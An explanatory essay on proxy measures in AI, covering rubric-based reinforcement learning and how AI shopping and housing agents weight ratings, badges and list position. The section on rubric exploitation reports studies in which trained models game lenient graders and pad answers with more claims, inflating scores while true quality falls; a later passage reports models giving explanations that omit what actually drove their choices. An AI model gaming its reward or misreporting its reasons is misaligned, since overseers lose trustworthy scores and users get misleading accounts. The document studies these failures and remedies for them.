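One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends about 150 to avoid correcting the acidity too fast. The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula (weight 1.0) and uses the patient's data correctly (0.7) but recommends the full 780 earns 1.7 out of 5.3, a score of 0.32. Another criterion (0.7) requires the steps of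 the calculation followed by the adjusted dose. A lenient grader might award it for the steps alone, which would raise the dangerous answer's score to 0.45.

A second answer recommends 150, explains why and warns against correcting too fast, but it shows no arithmetic and scores only 0.49. An additive model requires the criteria to be independent, and these are not, because correct arithmetic is worth little if the dose is dangerous.

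Rubrics still produced better models than a grader's plain rating from 1 to 10. In the best version, the grader read the rubric but gave one overall rating, which worked better than the weighted sum. This version improved results by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on a multiple-choice science test. Part of the HealthBench gain may come from learning what the grader rates highly, since the same model graded both the training and the test. The science test mostly avoids this problem because its questions have known answers.

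The weights made little difference. Models trained without the labels scored 38.8 per cent on part of HealthBench, and models trained with them scored 37.2 per cent. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 per cent. These results fit the older finding that equal weights often do well when several measurements indicate one outcome. They suggest that the choice of criteria matters more than their exact weights.

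### How models exploit rubrics

A model in training can exploit either mistakes by the grader or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these problems by having a panel of three stronger models check the results. They trained some models with a weak grader and others with a strong one. On medical questions, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of criteria and the strong grader on 92 per cent.

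The weak grader's scores rose sharply during training, but the panel found much less improvement. Among the medical criteria that the grader newly marked as met, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39 to 65 per cent. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Over a third of the errors involved criteria with several parts, where the grader accepted an answer that met only some of them, as the lenient grader did in the bicarbonate example. In other cases, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a related but different point.

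A stronger grader did not fix the gaps in the rubric. On medical questions, the panel compared answers from the original model and a model trained with the strong grader. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

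Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting explains the result. About 90 per cent of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 per cent depended on whether they were correct or left something out. A longer answer with more claims therefore meets more criteria, even if some of the claims are false. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include much more easily than they can list all the ways it could mislead. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation. Language models also made all the judgements, so a shared tendency to favour short answers could account for part of the result.

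In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed the same problem over time. They trained a model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench's hardest questions every 20 steps, using both the training grader and a stronger one. The training grader's score rose to 72 per cent, while the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger grader's score fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46. Even if the stronger grader is too strict, constant strictness would not make its score fall while the training grader's score rose.

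Their remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so that the model cannot rely on any one of them. In the science runs, this raised the final score from about 46 to 53 per cent. Stopping the original run near step 200 would have kept the score at about 67 per cent, but the developer would have needed the stronger grader to know when to stop, which costs at least 20 times as much per word. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper warning sign, a comparison of how likely the model is to write the same answers with and without the rubric in its instructions. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

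Other researchers work directly on the graders and rubrics. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a grader known biases to see when a model starts to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins, which is also the easiest time to add criteria that check for false claims and padding.

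## Measurable stand-ins an assistant uses when choosing for someone

A trained assistant also faces the proxy problem when it chooses something for a user. People ask for a restful holiday, a reliable washing machine or a flat where they will sleep well, but the assistant has to choose from listings that give prices, distances and review scores.

### Three flats and a main road

A natural attribute for good sleep would be the number of bad nights a month, but no listing gives that. The assistant finds three suitable flats, with these details (all the numbers in this example are invented):

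| Flat | Monthly rent | Distance from main road | Former tenants' review score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,000 | 50 m | 4.2 |
| B | £1,120 | 250 m | 4.5 |
| C | £1,300 | 450 m | 4.8 |

Distance and review score are both proxies for sleep. Distance affects traffic noise, but not noise from neighbours or which way the bedroom faces. The review score covers everything the tenants cared about, including the kitchen and how quickly the landlord fixes the boiler.

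The assistant recommends C, saying it is the quietest flat and has the best reviews. Nobody told the assistant how much rent a quieter flat is worth, so it had to decide. Suppose it in effect gave distance a weight of 0.6 and rent 0.4, because the user mentioned sleep and not money. C then scores 0.60, B 0.54 and A 0.40. These weights imply that 400 metres are worth £450 a month, but the assistant doesn't tell the user this. Splitting the 0.6 between distance and review score would give the same totals, because B is halfway between A and C on both.

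Suppose the user would pay £30 a month to have one fewer bad night. The weight of 0.6 is then right if living 400 metres further from the road prevents 15 bad nights a month. If the link is weaker, the ranking changes. The table shows what each flat is worth compared with A, after the extra rent:

| | 400 m prevents 15 bad nights | 400 m prevents 10 | 400 m prevents 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight of distance | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
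| Flat A | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Flat B | +£105 | +£30 | −£60 |
| Flat C | +£150 | £0 | −£180 |

A is best if the 400 metres prevent fewer than 8 bad nights, B if they prevent between 8 and 12, and C if they prevent more than 12. With the weakest link in the table, recommending C leaves the user £180 a month worse off by their own values.

The link may also differ between flats. If A's bedroom faces a courtyard and C is above a bar, the user might have five bad nights a month in A and nine in C. They would then pay £300 more in rent for C and sleep worse. The assistant would have done better to look for a floor plan than to adjust the weight.

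### What affects an AI agent's choice

An AI agent is an assistant that can act for the user, for example by placing an order. Researchers have measured what affects agents' choices by randomly changing the listings the agents see.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop displaying eight products in two rows. They asked three models to buy something that would suit a typical person. In 500 scenarios for each of eight kinds of product, they shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. The table shows how often each model would choose a product it would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time. The figures for price and position follow from the paper's estimated coefficients.

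| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10 per cent lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Top row instead of bottom | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

The effect of position is an error, since the researchers assigned positions at random. It could be a kind of proxy bias if the models use position as a sign of quality, on the basis that shops put their best products at the top. But telling the models to ignore position made little difference, which suggests that they were not using it this way.

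A rating and an "Overall Pick" badge are proxies for quality, so they deserve some weight. For GPT-4.1, a rating 0.1 stars higher offset a price 67 per cent higher. That seems like a lot of weight, but the experiment cannot show that it is too much without a measure of how much better the higher-rated products are.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which the researchers decided what each customer wanted. Agents acting for customers ask agents acting for restaurants or building contractors for offers, and each customer wants certain items and amenities at the lowest price. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1, at the low end of that range, chose the third offer 13 per cent of the time. The agents were mostly accepting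 the first adequate offer without comparing it with others, which is not proxy bias. An agent with this habit might rent the user the flat whose landlord replied first.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses display fake credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin guide. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent these businesses more payments. Credentials were not among the customers' stated wants, so any weight on them was too much. This comes closer to overweighting a proxy, although the models may have believed a false claim that would be useful in a real market.

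Rewording can affect choices without adding any information. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave seven models pairs of matched products and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price until a model chose it only half the time. One of the largest price premiums came from writing "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" on one product and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other. The two sentences state the same fact, so this is a framing effect. "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" does add information and works as a proxy for quality.

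Their method also shows why a percentage of choices is a poor measure of weight. In six conditions, models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95 per cent of the time when prices were equal. But the price premium needed to cancel out the sentence's effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent.

### What a review point is worth

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models on pairs of similar products in an online shop. For 14 of the models, a higher rating made a product 34 to 81 percentage points more likely to be chosen. For 30 people who saw the same pairs, the effect was 5 points and not statistically significant. Cherep and colleagues point out that customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality, so the models' behaviour looks like proxy bias.

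However, the percentages reflect both how much weight ratings get and how consistently the chooser applies that weight. A model that chooses very consistently will nearly always pick the higher-rated of two similar products, even if it gives ratings only a little weight. People are less consistent, so the same weight shifts their choices less.

Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, divides each model's response to review scores by its response to price, which separates the weight a model gives to reviews from how consistently it chooses. The study gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, with prices and some other details varied. Five models were unusable because they picked the first hotel 88 to 100 per cent of the time. For the 20 with reliable estimates, one extra point on a ten-point review scale was worth between $68 and $1,071 a night, with a median of $269, for a room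 that costs about $250. Estimates for people range from zero to about $61.

This is the strongest evidence so far that models may give a proxy too much weight, but it has weaknesses. The human figures come from studies of hotel prices and real bookings, which measure something slightly different, and nobody has given people the same 3,600 choices. The prompt described no traveller or budget, so the models had no particular person's money to consider. The amounts also depend on the format, since the value Phi-4 Mini placed on a review point fell from $1,020 to $147 when it reasoned in writing before answering. Even if models do value review scores more than people do, people's own weights may be wrong.

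In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro valued a free minibar, a guest smartphone and a hotel room's cancellation policy about as much as people do, while Llama 3.3 70B greatly overvalued the smartphone.

Models also seem to give more weight to ratings that are more reliable. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve models choose among five imaginary hotels with randomly assigned features. Raising a hotel's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 made it 32 percentage points more likely to be chosen, and the effect was larger when the hotel had more reviews. This is sensible, because an average of 2,100 reviews is more precise than an average of 45. But even a precise rating can be a poor guide to how well guests slept if it mostly reflects how much they liked the breakfast.

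The same study found that an eco-label was worth $65 a night when the models chose for a couple who cared about sustainability, and $37 when they chose for a family who had mentioned only their children and their budget. The family may care about the environment too, but $37 a night is a lot to spend for them without knowing whether they do.

### Do models share the human bias?

Language models may share people's tendency to overweight proxies and to give an attribute extra weight when it is expressed as a number instead of in words, but as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether they do.

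There are reasons to expect AI assistants to give proxies too much weight. Models learn from human writing and human ratings, and some of their behaviour resembles the shortcut that best explained the results of Fischer and colleagues' 1987 experiment, in which people set weights from a general sense of what matters. When Cherep and colleagues added one sentence about the user to the prompt, such as "The user is on a tight budget," the models decided almost entirely on the attribute it mentioned. A model told that a user cares about sleep might put nearly all its weight on distance from the road.

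A model can instantly multiply the strength of the link between a proxy and a goal by the value of that goal. People probably take shortcuts partly because this multiplication is hard to do in their heads.

The evidence on ranges is also indirect. Cherep and colleagues found that small differences in price or rating were enough to affect choices, while much larger ones added little. This resembles range insensitivity, although they measured choices rather than weights. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated how the outcomes of gambles would feel. When they rated outcomes one at a time, each extra amount changed the rating by less than the one before. When they could see other outcomes, their ratings were closer to proportional to the amounts. These were ratings of feelings rather than weights, but showing a model the whole range may help it, as swing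 weighting is meant to help people.

Researchers could cheaply repeat the 1987 experiment with models. They would ask a model how much rent it would trade for fewer bad nights and, in a separate session, how much it would trade for distance from a road, stating how many bad nights the distance prevents. The first answer gives the correct price for the distance, and Buecheler and colleagues' method could measure both in pounds. If the model used the human shortcut, it would pay almost as much for 400 metres when that distance prevented 4 bad nights as when it prevented 15.

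### Inferring what people care about

An assistant could try to work out a user's objectives from past behaviour instead of asking. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for communities on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down. It uses 19 attributes, including formality, humour and values such as security and tradition.

First, a large language model rewrites comments to have more or less of one attribute while keeping the meaning. Small models learn from pairs of these versions to judge how much of the attribute any text has. Another model then learns how much each attribute matters in each community by predicting which of two comments got more net votes. The results showed, for example, that members of a history forum value long answers and members of a forum about malicious compliance value sarcasm.

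The system predicted the preferred comment 84.9 per cent of the time across 45 communities, compared with 57.9 per cent for GPT-4o, which was not trained on the votes. A version without the attributes reached 83.7 per cent, so the attributes help explain the predictions more than they improve accuracy. On comments from a later period, accuracy fell to 69.3 per cent.

PrefPalette models communities rather than individuals, and Li and colleagues did not have people directly validate the attributes. They acknowledge that preferences also depend on things outside the 19 attributes, such as factual correctness. Votes are themselves a proxy, much like the thumbs-up ratings developers use in training.

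A person's choices reflect both their values and their beliefs, as the minister's weight on emissions did, so even a system that predicted those choices perfectly could not separate the two. A user who will pay £450 a month to live 400 metres further from a road may value avoiding a bad night at £30 and believe the distance prevents 15 of them a month, or value it at £112.50 and believe the distance prevents 4. If the user's belief is wrong, an assistant that copies their choices will repeat the mistake.

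### Telling the user about the stand-in

An assistant could deal with this by naming the objective, disclosing the proxy, saying how well it predicts the objective, and asking about the objective itself. For the flats, it might write:

"You want to sleep well, but the listings don't include bedroom noise levels, so I compared distance from the main road, which is only a rough guide. C costs £300 a month more than A and is worth it only if traffic would often wake you in A. What usually wakes you at night?"

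If the user says that heat wakes them, the assistant should give distance little weight and look for shade and windows that open. If they say traffic wakes them, it can ask how often and check which way each bedroom faces. The user still has to say how much a good night's sleep is worth to them, because models guess this unreliably. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) reports that models put erratic prices on a user's walking, waiting, hunger and pain, and in one case would accept €1 for a ten-hour wait.

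*From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026) similarly argues that assistants could show users the assumptions behind a recommendation. But an assistant may not describe its own reasons accurately. In Baig and colleagues' experiment, list position influenced choices more than hotel brand did, yet the models mentioned position in fewer than 1 per cent of their explanations, while one model mentioned brand in 55 per cent. Asking the models for their reasons before they chose hardly changed how much weight they gave each factor. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models comparing texts favoured those labelled as written by an expert or a human, but acknowledged the label in at most 2 per cent of their explanations.

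A disclosure is more trustworthy if it describes a calculation the assistant actually ran. The assistant could write down the weights first, score the flats with a simple program, and show the user how much money 400 metres is worth under those weights. A developer can also check the explanation by changing the distances in the listings and seeing whether the recommendation changes as it should.

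### When a question is worth the user's time

People delegate a choice partly to avoid thinking about every detail, so an assistant that asks ten questions about sleep defeats that purpose. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommendation systems, assesses whether clarifying questions are relevant and not redundant. A question about a proxy is most useful when the answer could change the choice.

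Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that the 400 metres prevent 15, 10 or 4 bad nights. B is the best choice on average, worth £25 a month more than A, but knowing the true number would raise the average gain over A to £60. A question that revealed the number would therefore be worth £35 a month to the user, which easily justifies a minute of their time. But if all three flats cost the same, C would be best as long as distance helps at all, and the assistant could recommend it without asking and mention why.

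Users may also want the measurable attribute itself. Someone who asks for a flat at least 300 metres from a main road may care about cleaner air, a child who plays outside, or not seeing traffic. Distance may be the objective, or it may serve several objectives the assistant doesn't know about. In *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, choosing which version of the user to serve is a question of autonomy and paternalism as well as a technical one. An assistant that kept correcting the request because distance is a poor predictor of sleep quality would be replacing the user's objective with its own.

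The assistant can respect the limit and still mention that A has a quiet bedroom and costs £120 a month less than B, the cheapest flat that comes close to it. If the user repeats the limit, the assistant should apply it without asking for a reason, because some people give a distance to avoid telling a company about their insomnia.
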